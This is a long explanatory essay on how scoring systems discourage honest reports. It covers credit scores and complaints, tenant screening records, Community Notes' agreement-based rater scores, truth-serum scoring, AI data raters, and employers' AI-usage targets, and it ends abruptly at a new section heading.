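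Most of the complaints are also about the scoring system itself. The most common credit card complaint in 2025 concerned a credit report or score. The CFPB attributes the rise in debt collection complaints largely to people finding debts they did not recognise on their credit reports. People who dispute their scores may still not complain about a hidden fee or an abusive debt collector.

No published study appears to isolate a chilling effect of credit scores on complaints. The 5.8 million complaints are good evidence that scored people still complain, but they can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many people had a valid complaint and didn't make it.

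### Wrongful rejections leave no trace

Disputes can correct errors in a credit report, but a lender can also make a bad prediction from accurate data. These mistakes are hard for the lender to notice because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that name by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A "label" is the outcome the model predicts, and the labels are "selective" because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

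Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts the 600 with the highest scores and rejects the other 400. Of the 600, 570 repay and 30 default. The lender can't see how many of the 400 it rejected would have repaid, and the table shows two possibilities.

| | Score works well | Score works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants who default | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
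| What the lender's records show | 600 loans, 30 defaults | 600 loans, 30 defaults |

In the first case, the lender has good reason to refuse the 400 applicants as a group, although 300 of them would have repaid. In the second case, they are as reliable as the people it accepted, so the cutoff turns away 380 good customers with no benefit. The lender's records are identical in both cases, with a 5% default rate, and if it retrains its model only on people it accepted, it still learns nothing about those it refused.

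Complaints help much less with wrong predictions than with factual errors. A rejected applicant can show that a debt belongs to her ex-husband, but she can't show that she would have repaid a loan she never got, and she may not even suspect that the prediction was wrong.

The lender could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it lent to 40 of the 400, it should expect about ten defaults in the first case and two in the second. The test costs money, and the lender may be reluctant to make loans it expects to lose money on. The lender can also check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, which is one method of what the industry calls reject inference. But people whom every lender rejects have no other loans to check, and lenders that rely on the same credit reports are likely to reject many of the same people.

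### When going to court marks a tenant

Landlords also never learn whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. Many American landlords pay a screening company to search credit files and court records and return a report, sometimes with a score or a recommendation. Citron and Pasquale note that landlords can also report to data brokers the tenants they consider bad. Federal law generally allows a screening report to include a lawsuit for seven years, no matter who won.

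Suppose a tenant's heating breaks in January and her landlord ignores her calls. Nearly every state requires landlords to keep homes fit to live in, under the warranty of habitability. In many states she can withhold some of the rent until the landlord repairs the heating, but the landlord may respond by filing for eviction. Even if she wins, a future landlord may see her name in an eviction case. Suing for repairs also leaves a court record. The credit rule doesn't protect her, because suing a landlord is not a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act.

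In New York City, screening companies compiled reports from housing court records, and tenants' lawyers called these reports a blacklist. A 2019 state law forbids landlords from rejecting applicants because of a past or pending case with a landlord. But rejected applicants still have to find out why they were turned down, since the landlord can just choose someone else.

In *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), Porton, Gromis and Desmond examined millions of eviction court records from 12 states. On average, 22% of a state's records were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. A tenant who knows this has reason to avoid court even if she is sure she would win.

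Tenants rarely use the warranty. *The Implied Warranty of Habitability Lives* (Franzese, Gorin and Guzik, 2016) examined more than 40,000 eviction cases from 2014 in Essex County, New Jersey. Only 80 tenants, or 0.2%, argued in their defense that their home was unfit to live in. Many of the others presumably lived in decent homes, so this figure alone doesn't show how many gave up a valid claim.

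Nicole Summers came closer to measuring that in *The Limits of Good Law* (2020). She studied New York City eviction cases over unpaid rent and identified tenants whose homes had conditions bad enough to support a claim. Fewer than 2% of them got a rent reduction. Having a lawyer improved a tenant's chances, but many tenants with lawyers and valid claims still got no reduction. The tenants who got no reduction include both those who raised the problem and those who never mentioned it.

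Neither study shows that fear of a record kept tenants quiet. By the time a tenant could raise the defence, her landlord had already filed the case, so much of the damage to her record was done. Fear is more likely to affect her earlier decision about whether to withhold rent or sue, and a study of court cases leaves out everyone who decided against it. Many tenants also don't know their rights or can't miss work for a hearing, and most, unlike most landlords, have no lawyer.

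These barriers can combine. In an invented example, a tenant has a 50% chance of winning a $1,500 rent reduction, so she expects to gain $750. Going to court would cost her $300 in lost wages, so she would sue if nobody kept a record. But she also sees a 30% chance that the record will cost her $2,000 when she next moves. That adds $600, for a total expected cost of $900, so she doesn't sue. A free lawyer who raised her chance of winning to 80% would increase her expected gain to $1,200, and she would sue despite the record. Either sealing the record or providing a lawyer would lead her to sue, so a researcher can't tell from her silence alone which barrier caused it.

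Two changes in the law make it possible to separate the effect of the risk from an eviction record from the effect of lacking a lawyer. Since 2017 California has kept most eviction filings out of public view unless the landlord wins within 60 days, which reduces the risk from a record but doesn't give anyone a lawyer. New York City began offering free lawyers to low-income tenants that year, starting in a few postcodes, but this didn't reduce the risk from a record. A researcher could compare how often tenants withheld rent over repairs before and after each change, using surveys as well as court files to include tenants who never reached a judge.

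## Scoring reviewers by how far they agree with others

Under consensus-based scoring, reviewers lose points just for disagreeing with the final group verdict, much as a tenant who takes her landlord to court risks a lasting record of the dispute. A reviewer's job is to say what she thinks, so if the score changes her answer, the platform loses the information it asked her for.

The best-documented example is Community Notes, a system for adding context to misleading posts on the social network X. Twitter (now X) launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers called contributors write short notes about posts and rate each other's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm uses these ratings to choose which notes everyone sees. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check whether scoring changes what reviewers report.

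### How the algorithm selects notes

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Community Notes looks instead for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach called bridging. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits this model to the ratings:

r = μ + h + i + f·g

- r is the rating that one contributor gives one note.
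- μ is the general level of ratings across the system.
- h is the contributor's leniency, or tendency to call any note helpful.
- i is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else in the model.
- f is the contributor's viewpoint, as a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- g is the note's position on the same line.

The algorithm estimates f and g from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that f·g is positive when the contributor and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

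The algorithm fits values to predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for h and i but only 0.03 for f and g. The model therefore tends to attribute a note's support to shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from both sides to get a high i.

The table compares two invented notes, with μ = 0.3 and two contributors of average leniency (h = 0).

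| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (i) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Position (g) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Predicted rating from a contributor at f = 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Predicted rating from a contributor at f = −0.7 | 0.68 | −0.02 |

The first contributor likes both notes equally, but the second likes only Note A. Community Notes displays notes with an i of at least 0.40, so readers see Note A but not Note B. Most proposed notes stay hidden. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never got one that reached "helpful" status.

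### How contributors earn their standing

In September 2022 Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and would need a score of five to write notes. The score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches its eventual status. It falls when the rating is the opposite of that status, according to the rules quoted by Social Media Today. A note that never reaches a status doesn't change anyone's score, so contributors who want to write have little reason to spend time on notes that split the two camps.

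Agreement also affects whose ratings count. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the algorithm scores notes once, leaves out some contributors, and scores the notes again. To stay in, a contributor must have matched the notes' final status in at least 66% of her eligible ratings, after a heavy deduction for each abusive note she rated helpful. A rating is eligible only if she made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before its status was known, so she has to guess the outcome.

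The people who built Community Notes had reasons for scoring reviewers by how far they agree with others. In *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the team, Keith Coleman recalls that contributions in the pilot were of very mixed quality. Anyone can also download the code and look for ways to manipulate it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which a small fraction of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from appearing.

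Agreement can be a sensible guide to quality. If nine reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A reviewer who often disagrees with such a majority is probably careless. But if all nine report what they expect the others to say, their majority may be little more reliable than one reviewer, because they could all be repeating the same guess.

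### What changed after October 2022

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that contributors had begun to vote with the expected outcome. They used the public notes and ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and took 1 October 2022 as the start of the new policy. X doesn't publish its estimates of viewpoint, so they re-ran its open-source algorithm week by week on all the ratings up to that point. The contributors' estimates formed a larger and a smaller cluster on opposite sides of zero, which the researchers call the majority and the minority.

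The share of contributors in the minority cluster fell from 41.6% before the cutoff to 36.2% after it. Those who remained also moved closer to the middle on average.

Newcomers could have changed these shares without anyone changing their mind, so Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 contributors who were active both before and after the cutoff. The correlation between these contributors' ratings and f·g, the match between a contributor's viewpoint and a note's, fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so viewpoint predicted ratings much less well after the cutoff. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the team shuffled ratings between the two periods 1,000 times and found that differences that large were very rare (p = 0.004).

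Among posts that got a new note, the share on controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points in the 12 weeks after the cutoff. The number of notes on these topics may still have risen, since Poynter (2022) reported that contributors wrote an average of 41 notes a day just before Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October and 131 a day just after.

The chance that a note on a controversial post would reach "helpful" status rose too, from 6.1% to 12.6%. For other topics it rose much more, from 6.2% to 19.9%. Twitter had relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which helps explain both increases.

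The share of minority contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 points relative to other contributors' share. Their total number of ratings didn't fall, so they appear to have moved to safer subjects.

These results depend on how the researchers sorted topics. They classed arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. Their main classifier and a language model chose the same topic for only about 11% of notes. But ratings shifted away from controversial topics under all three classifiers they tried, so a quirk in one of them can't explain the whole pattern.

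### Did the scoring cause the change?

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the results as strategic conformity, in which minority contributors rate according to what they expect the platform to decide. The timing of the rules makes this interpretation harder to accept. In a post on 21 December 2022, quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), Community Notes said it was extending the September requirement from new contributors to everyone.

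All 1,202 people in the correlation test had joined before October, and the test used ratings up to 1 January 2023. The requirement to earn the right to write therefore applied to them only for the last week and a half before that date, when most of the period after the cutoff had already passed.

Another comparison has the same problem. Between October and January, the estimated viewpoints of established contributors moved towards the majority, while those of people who joined after the cutoff barely moved. If the requirement to unlock writing caused conformity, it should have affected the newcomers first. But the newcomers may have conformed from their first day, leaving no shift to measure. Established contributors may also have started to care about their new scores before the rule applied to them, or guessed that it soon would.

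Scoring by agreement may also have begun before the cutoff. The rules on whose ratings count have special provisions for notes written before and after 18 May 2022, which suggests that contributors already had some reason to match the outcome that spring. If so, the study compares two strengths of the same incentive.

A great deal else happened at Twitter that autumn:

- Twitter began admitting larger groups of contributors, and in early October it made notes visible to users across the United States.
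- Musk completed his purchase in late October, and the American midterm elections followed on 8 November.
- In the weeks after the purchase, Twitter changed the algorithm to identify more low-quality notes and restrict their authors, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved ‘Community Notes’ as Community Flags His Fake News*.
- From 11 December, people everywhere could see notes, Social Media Today (2022) reported.

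Some of these events could produce the same results without conformity. The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint relative to everyone else's, so an influx of newcomers can shift a long-standing contributor's estimate even if she rates notes as she did before. Publicity may also have attracted people with less serious interests. Poynter found that dozens of the notes that became public just after the purchase were about Birdwatch itself, and one was about the vaccination status of a red panda at the Toronto Zoo.

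The algorithm also became worse at predicting the next week's ratings, with its average squared error rising by 76%. Conformity could explain this by making ratings depend on raters' guesses about the outcome, which the model leaves out. An influx of new raters with short rating histories could also explain it. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, warned that the algorithm's estimates were noisy because a typical note in the early data had only four ratings.

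The size of the shift depends on the version of X's code. The share of established contributors on the minority side fell by 6.6 points between October and January with the 2022 version, and by 3.0 points with the 2025 version.

Even if the scoring did change how people rated, they may have become fairer. The link between viewpoint and ratings would weaken if contributors stopped approving notes just because their own side wrote them. Twitter said it wanted the new process to encourage more thoughtful ratings, and Community Notes later said the process had greatly improved the quality of notes. The public data contain what people reported but not what they privately thought, so they can't show whether a contributor became more careful or hid her opinion.

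The December extension offers a better test of whether the rule causes conformity. When it was announced, some established contributors already had the five points they needed, while others now had to earn them. If the rule causes conformity, the second group should have moved towards the expected outcome more than the first. The groups would differ in other ways, since people with five points had presumably agreed with outcomes more often already. But Musk, the elections and the newcomers affected both groups at once. The ratings needed for the comparison are public.

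### The reviewer's choice

Alimohammadi and colleagues also model how a reviewer decides what to report. She wants to report her own view, but she also wants to stay close to the outcome she expects. In simplified form, she chooses the report r that makes this total as small as possible:

(r − b)² + λ(r − m)²

Here b is her private view, m is the outcome she expects, and λ (lambda) is how much she cares about matching it. The first term grows as she moves away from her own view, and the second grows as she moves away from the group's. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best report:

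r = (b + λm) / (1 + λ)

Suppose she thinks a note is poor (b = 0.2) but expects the majority to like it (m = 0.8), and she cares half as much about matching as about honesty (λ = 0.5). Her best report is (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.4. Contributors can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. Her own view is closest to "not helpful", but her best report is closest to "somewhat helpful", so she clicks "somewhat helpful". With the same b and m, any λ above about 0.09 would change her click.

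Suppose ten reviewers rate the note. Six privately rate it 0.9, four rate it 0.2, and all of them expect 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the six report about 0.87 and the four report 0.4. The average rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.7 to 0.47. The reported ratings make the note look more popular and the disagreement look milder than they really are. Adding reviewers with the same mix of opinions wouldn't help, because they would all shift their ratings towards the same expected outcome.

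Alimohammadi and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If reviewers give any weight to the expected outcome, the algorithm's estimate settles on the wrong value for at least one note, however many people rate. The algorithm also counts some moderate members of the minority as part of the majority, so the platform underestimates how many people disagree.

The proof assumes that reviewers conform at least as much on controversial notes as on others, although some people might insist on honesty precisely when a subject matters to them. The model also assumes that every reviewer submits a rating, but real contributors can skip a note, which leaves no record of their opinion.

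Jay Baxter, the engineer who led work on the algorithm, says contributors have a reason to rate according to their actual views, because ratings help decide which notes appear. That reason and the opposing wish to protect one's standing can both influence the same rating, and the model can't measure which is stronger.

Conformity can also improve a rating. If the reviewer's 0.2 came from a hasty reading and her 0.8 from long experience of similar notes, 0.4 may be closer to the truth than her private view.

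### Weighting reviewers by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop rewarding agreement and give more influence to reviewers whose errors are stable. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the usual model and predict every rating.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual rating. For each reviewer, square these errors and average them to get a variance, σ².
3. Fit the model again, giving each reviewer a weight of 1/σ².

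Suppose a minority reviewer's ratings always differ from the model's predictions by 0.1, above or below. Her variance is 0.01 and her weight is 100. A majority reviewer whose ratings always differ by 0.4 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of 6.25. The minority reviewer counts 16 times as much, even if she often disagrees with the final verdict, because the predictions already account for her viewpoint.

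On Community Notes data up to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 5.7%. The difference suggests that it improved typical predictions far more than the worst ones.

The method assumes that a reviewer whose ratings the model predicts well is also informative, which can be wrong. A partisan who approves every note from his own side and rejects the rest is easy to predict. A careful reviewer who disagrees with her side when the evidence requires it is harder to predict, and may lose influence as a result. Yet bridging depends on reviewers like her, because their ratings show when a note has support from both sides.

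The mathematical guarantee also assumes that everyone reports honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule's effect on people's incentives is a separate question. They tested the rule on ratings that contributors had made under the old rules. If X adopted it, contributors could learn that being predictable gives them influence and start voting along party lines.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

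Peer prediction methods score a person's answer by comparing it with other people's answers, but they try to reward honesty even from someone who expects to be in the minority.

In the original version, the platform treats each reviewer's answer as a clue to what another reviewer will say. Suppose the platform knows from experience that when one reviewer finds a note helpful, a second agrees 90% of the time, and that when the first finds it unhelpful, the second still calls it helpful 60% of the time. Under consensus scoring, a reviewer who finds the note unhelpful would do best to call it helpful, because the other reviewer probably will.

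Under peer prediction, her answer sets a forecast of the other reviewer's answer, and her penalty is the forecast's squared error. If she says "unhelpful", the forecast gives a 60% chance that the other reviewer will say "helpful", which matches her belief, and her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she lies, the forecast is 90%, and her expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. She therefore expects a lower penalty for answering honestly, even though she expects the other reviewer to disagree with her.

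The platform has to know those percentages in advance, and reviewers can still collude. If everyone agrees to call every note helpful, each gets a penalty of only 0.01, lower than the penalty any of them could expect for being honest.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know the percentages. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then scores each answer like this:

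score = log (share of people who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of reviewers call a note unhelpful, but the geometric mean of their predictions was 25%. With natural logarithms, "unhelpful" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. "Helpful", at 60% against a prediction of 75%, scores about −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than reviewers predicted.

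This method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who dislikes a note will then expect dislike to be more common than the rest of the group expects. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be surprisingly common, even if she knows she is in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested this by asking 133 people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were fake. Some participants learned that the top third of their group by truth-serum score would earn $25 each, while in the control group the researchers chose the winners at random. Those paid for their scores claimed to recognise fewer fake items and about as many real ones, even when they could earn another 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

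That is good evidence that the method can reduce false claims, but people can check their own memories more easily than they can judge a disputed political note. The theory also assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them as a statistician would, and belong to a large group. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, and note that truth-telling is only one possible equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own answer).

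People also have to trust a formula that few will understand. Weaver and Prelec told participants that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in the journal *Science*. An honest answer can still get a low score, so a platform that suspended low scorers would punish some people for telling the truth.

Both methods also need someone to write the question first. Even if the courier in Florence honestly answered every survey question about her pay or her app, the company would not learn about the closed bridge unless a question covered it.

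### The people who rate AI answers

AI companies also depend on reviewers. They pay data workers to test systems and judge their output, for example by choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and use many of these judgements to train the systems. If workers choose the answer they think a checker expects, the system learns from their guess about the checker rather than from what they noticed.

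*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the advocacy group TechEquity and a branch of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. It lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work, and loss of access to work among the reasons they struggle to make ends meet.

Losing access would be serious for many of them, so L, the loss from a low score in the courier's inequality, is large. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

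Workers also reported conditions that make independent judgement difficult. In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose employer set an estimated time for each task, more than half said that time was often too short to do the task accurately.

Suppose a worker has to compare two answers about a medicine, and one sounds confident but gives the wrong dose. She suspects the dose is wrong, but checking would take longer than the task allows, and she expects most other raters to prefer the confident answer. If her quality score depends on agreement, she has a reason to choose that answer too. If she does, the company would record agreement among its raters, and training would push the chatbot slightly towards giving the wrong dose.

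The survey doesn't show that this happens. It covered working conditions and didn't compare the ratings workers gave with what they believed, or with ratings from people who weren't scored. The union also campaigns for better conditions, and 160 people can't represent the whole workforce. No published study appears to show that quality scores changed the ratings AI data workers gave.

The Community Notes study comes closer to measuring an effect on ratings, but its contributors were volunteers who could lose influence and the right to write notes. Data workers can lose their income, which gives them a stronger reason to conform. But they often judge things that have a correct answer, such as the dose of a medicine, and an employer who checks their work against an expert's answer gives them a reason to look for mistakes.

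Workers who don't fear a score could also give the wrong rating because they are rushed or poorly trained. A worker who has no time to check the dose may choose the confident answer because she believes it. To separate these causes, a company could give the same pairs of answers to three randomly chosen groups, with the same training and time limit. It would score one group by agreement with other raters, one by agreement with an expert, and one not at all. If the first group missed more of the errors the expert found than the other two did, scoring by agreement with other raters would be responsible.

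A worker who disagrees with an expected rating could also tell the company directly, or warn the public if it doesn't listen. Communications Workers of America argues that workers should be able to organise and bargain for better conditions without fear of violating restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Someone bound by such an agreement may think it safer to enter the expected rating.

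## Grading employees on how much they use AI

Employees who use AI tools are well placed to notice when the tools fail. A salesperson may find that the company's chatbot quotes last year's prices, and an engineer may find that AI-written code breaks a particular program. Their employer needs to hear about both problems. But many employers now measure how much each person uses AI, and some punish low use. An employee who gives up on a bad tool can then look worse than a colleague who keeps using it.

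A bad tool can raise an employee's usage figures. If the chatbot gets a price wrong and she has to ask three more times, she has made four queries instead of one, and her manager takes the higher count as a sign that she is keen to use it.

### Targets, leaderboards and appraisals

Companies mostly count queries (requests typed into a chatbot) or tokens (the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes). Software collects these counts automatically, while the benefits of AI may take months to appear and are hard to separate from other influences on a team's work. Some employees run up their counts on purpose, which people in the technology industry call "tokenmaxxing".

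Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked staff by activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched the counts anyway, according to Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

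Amazon shut down the Kirorank leaderboard on 29 May, the Miami Herald reported, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Accounts differ on whose leaderboard it was. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes Amazon itself as ranking its developers, but according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon called Kirorank a beta dashboard and not an official or approved tool. Either way, employees changed what they did because of the ranking, even though it officially had no consequences.

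A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. They used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. The leaderboard came down after press coverage, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy use. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive.

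Bosses quoted in December in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) said that AI use is now also part of formal appraisals. Junior staff feel the most pressure to use AI. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a study by SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported this pressure.

This pressure can distort what an employer learns. Employees can inflate their use, for example by asking the chatbot the same question forty times. They can overstate the benefit by telling a manager that it saved them a morning when it wasted one. They can also withhold criticism, for example by never mentioning the old prices. An employee may do one of these without the others. Someone who pads her count with jokes may still complain loudly about the tool, so padding doesn't show that she is withholding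 criticism.

### A company that demanded 200 queries a month

The best evidence on inflated use comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full text and time of every query that the company's employees sent to an internal AI assistant.

The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 sales, research, technical and administrative employees on 1 March 2025. The assistant ran on DeepSeek's language models and drew on the company's documents. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average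 monthly pay.

The target did get people to try the tool, and 59.1% had used it at least once by the end of June. This also matters for feedback, because people can't report a tool's faults until they have used it.

But many employees did just enough to comply. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. They also put off their queries. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's total, and each of the last few days accounted for 7 to 8%.

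Gong and colleagues classed a query as low-quality if it exactly repeated one the same person had sent earlier that month, or if a language model labelled it personal or off-task. Three people labelled 1,000 of the queries, and the model's labels closely matched the majority's. By this measure, 31% of queries were low-quality. The real share of padding could be higher, since the measure would miss an employee who reworded an old question or asked a sensible one and ignored the answer. But some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

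After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the target time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters cut the target to 100 in July, but announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

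This confusion made it possible to measure the effect of the lower target. If every branch had switched at once, a fall in queries might have come from the target or from something else that month, such as a holiday. With a staggered change, researchers can compare branches that have switched with branches that haven't. Suppose queries per person fall from 120 to 80 in a branch that switches, and from 110 to 100 in one that doesn't. The second branch suggests that 10 of the 40 lost queries would have disappeared anyway, so the lower target removed about 30. Gong and colleagues did this for all branches and months together with the equation

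queries by employee i in month t = aᵢ + mₜ + β × (1 if the branch uses the lower target, 0 if not) + error

Here aᵢ is the employee's usual level, mₜ covers anything that affected the whole company that month, and β is the effect of the lower target.

The lower target cut use by an estimated 28.7 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. About 90% of that drop, 26.0 queries, was in low-quality queries. The other 2.7 were work-related, a decrease too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error runs from about 12 fewer work-related queries to 6 more, so the company may have lost some useful ones.

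Employees still aimed for the target after it fell, but more of them went past it.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% |

Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7% under the lower target. This result is less secure because it covers only sales staff in eight branches (more than 500 people), although it held up when the researchers left out any one branch. The increase is also surprisingly large. If each padded query took two minutes, 29 of them would take about an hour a month, well under 1% of a full-time job. Sales staff may have gained more than that because they no longer had to rush through queries at the end of the month, but the study can't separate the possible causes.

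Branches were not randomly assigned to the lower target, and a branch that passed on good news quickly may also have been better run. However, the branches followed similar trends before they switched, and neither their staffing nor their earlier AI use predicted when they switched. With only 42 branches, these checks can miss moderate differences.

The complaints worked, at least in part. Headquarters lowered the target because of what employees said, without looking at what they had been typing. Branches passed the complaints on to headquarters, which was probably safer for employees than complaining in their own names. But the complaints were about the target, and the study does not give the number of employees who reported a wrong answer from the assistant. In 15 branches, employees were still working to the old target five months after headquarters had dropped it.

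### Do workers exaggerate how much AI helps?

*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, November 2026) reported that workers were lying about how much AI had helped them and felt pressure to use it even when it slowed them down. How common such exaggeration appears depends heavily on the question, because asking whether workers have ever exaggerated would include someone who did so once in a meeting, while asking whether they usually do would include only those who make a habit of it. The report is a good reason to look for overstated benefits, but a weak basis for estimating how many workers overstate them.

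A survey published that August seems at first to suggest the opposite. Propeller Insights questioned 2,037 working American adults for WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, and the share who admitted passing off AI's work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%.

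A worker who exaggerates her AI skills may still be frank about the tool, though. The fall in pretending could mean that people have learned more, or that they have become overconfident and no longer think they are pretending. WalkMe leans towards overconfidence, but it sells help and so has a commercial interest in that explanation. In its survey, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. A manager deciding whether to keep a tool would want to know that, but workers who admit it in a survey haven't necessarily told their manager.

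eWeek's *AI at Work* reports that 16% of employees surveyed by the staffing firm Howdy.com said they pretended to use AI, and 33% said that learning, using and checking it took as much time as working without it.

Employees can also have reasons to play down their use of AI. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs, 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using it, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), so someone who saves five hours a week might prefer to keep quiet about it. In an experiment with 961 American workers, people rated the writer of the same piece as lazier and less principled when they learned that AI had helped, according to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. Atlassian sells workplace software, but its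 experiment held the writing constant, which makes it better evidence than asking people whether they would mind.

Employees could therefore praise AI too much to look modern, or too little to keep their spare hours. None of these surveys shows which error is larger.

### Why executives and workers disagree

Executives tend to report larger benefits than their staff. In a survey described in Futurism's *Head in the Cloud*, 2% of executives said AI saved them no time, and 19% said it saved them more than 12 hours a week. Workers were more disillusioned. Steve McGarvey, who designs websites for people with impaired vision, said he couldn't count how often a chatbot had given him a completely wrong solution.

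The software company Asana found a similar gap among 1,000 Australian leaders and office workers. Executives rated how well their organisations were putting AI into practice at 75.2 out of 100, while workers rated it at 58.2 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). The gap was about 23 points in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and about 12 points in smaller ones.

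One explanation is that bad news gets lost on its way up to executives, and it has to pass through more layers of management in a large company. Another is that executives and their employees may both be right about how much time AI saves them, because they do different work. Executives spend much of their day reading, summarising and writing, which chatbots do well. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that time savings rose steeply with seniority, education and income. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

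The results also depend heavily on who is surveyed. The 9% in Lazer and colleagues' survey is a share of all workers, most of whom don't use AI regularly. Among those who use AI at least monthly, the share is about 20%. *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put the share saving eight hours at 42%. But BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed white-collar employees, managers and leaders in many countries, so its respondents were more likely to have jobs that suit AI.

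Executives are not always optimistic about their companies, either. The headline figure in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) suggests that many executives save time on their own work without seeing a gain across the business.

Different tasks probably explain a good part of the gap, and fear may explain some of the rest. To show that fear matters, a survey would have to compare what workers think of a tool with what they have told their boss about it.

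### Telling a manager that the tool doesn't help

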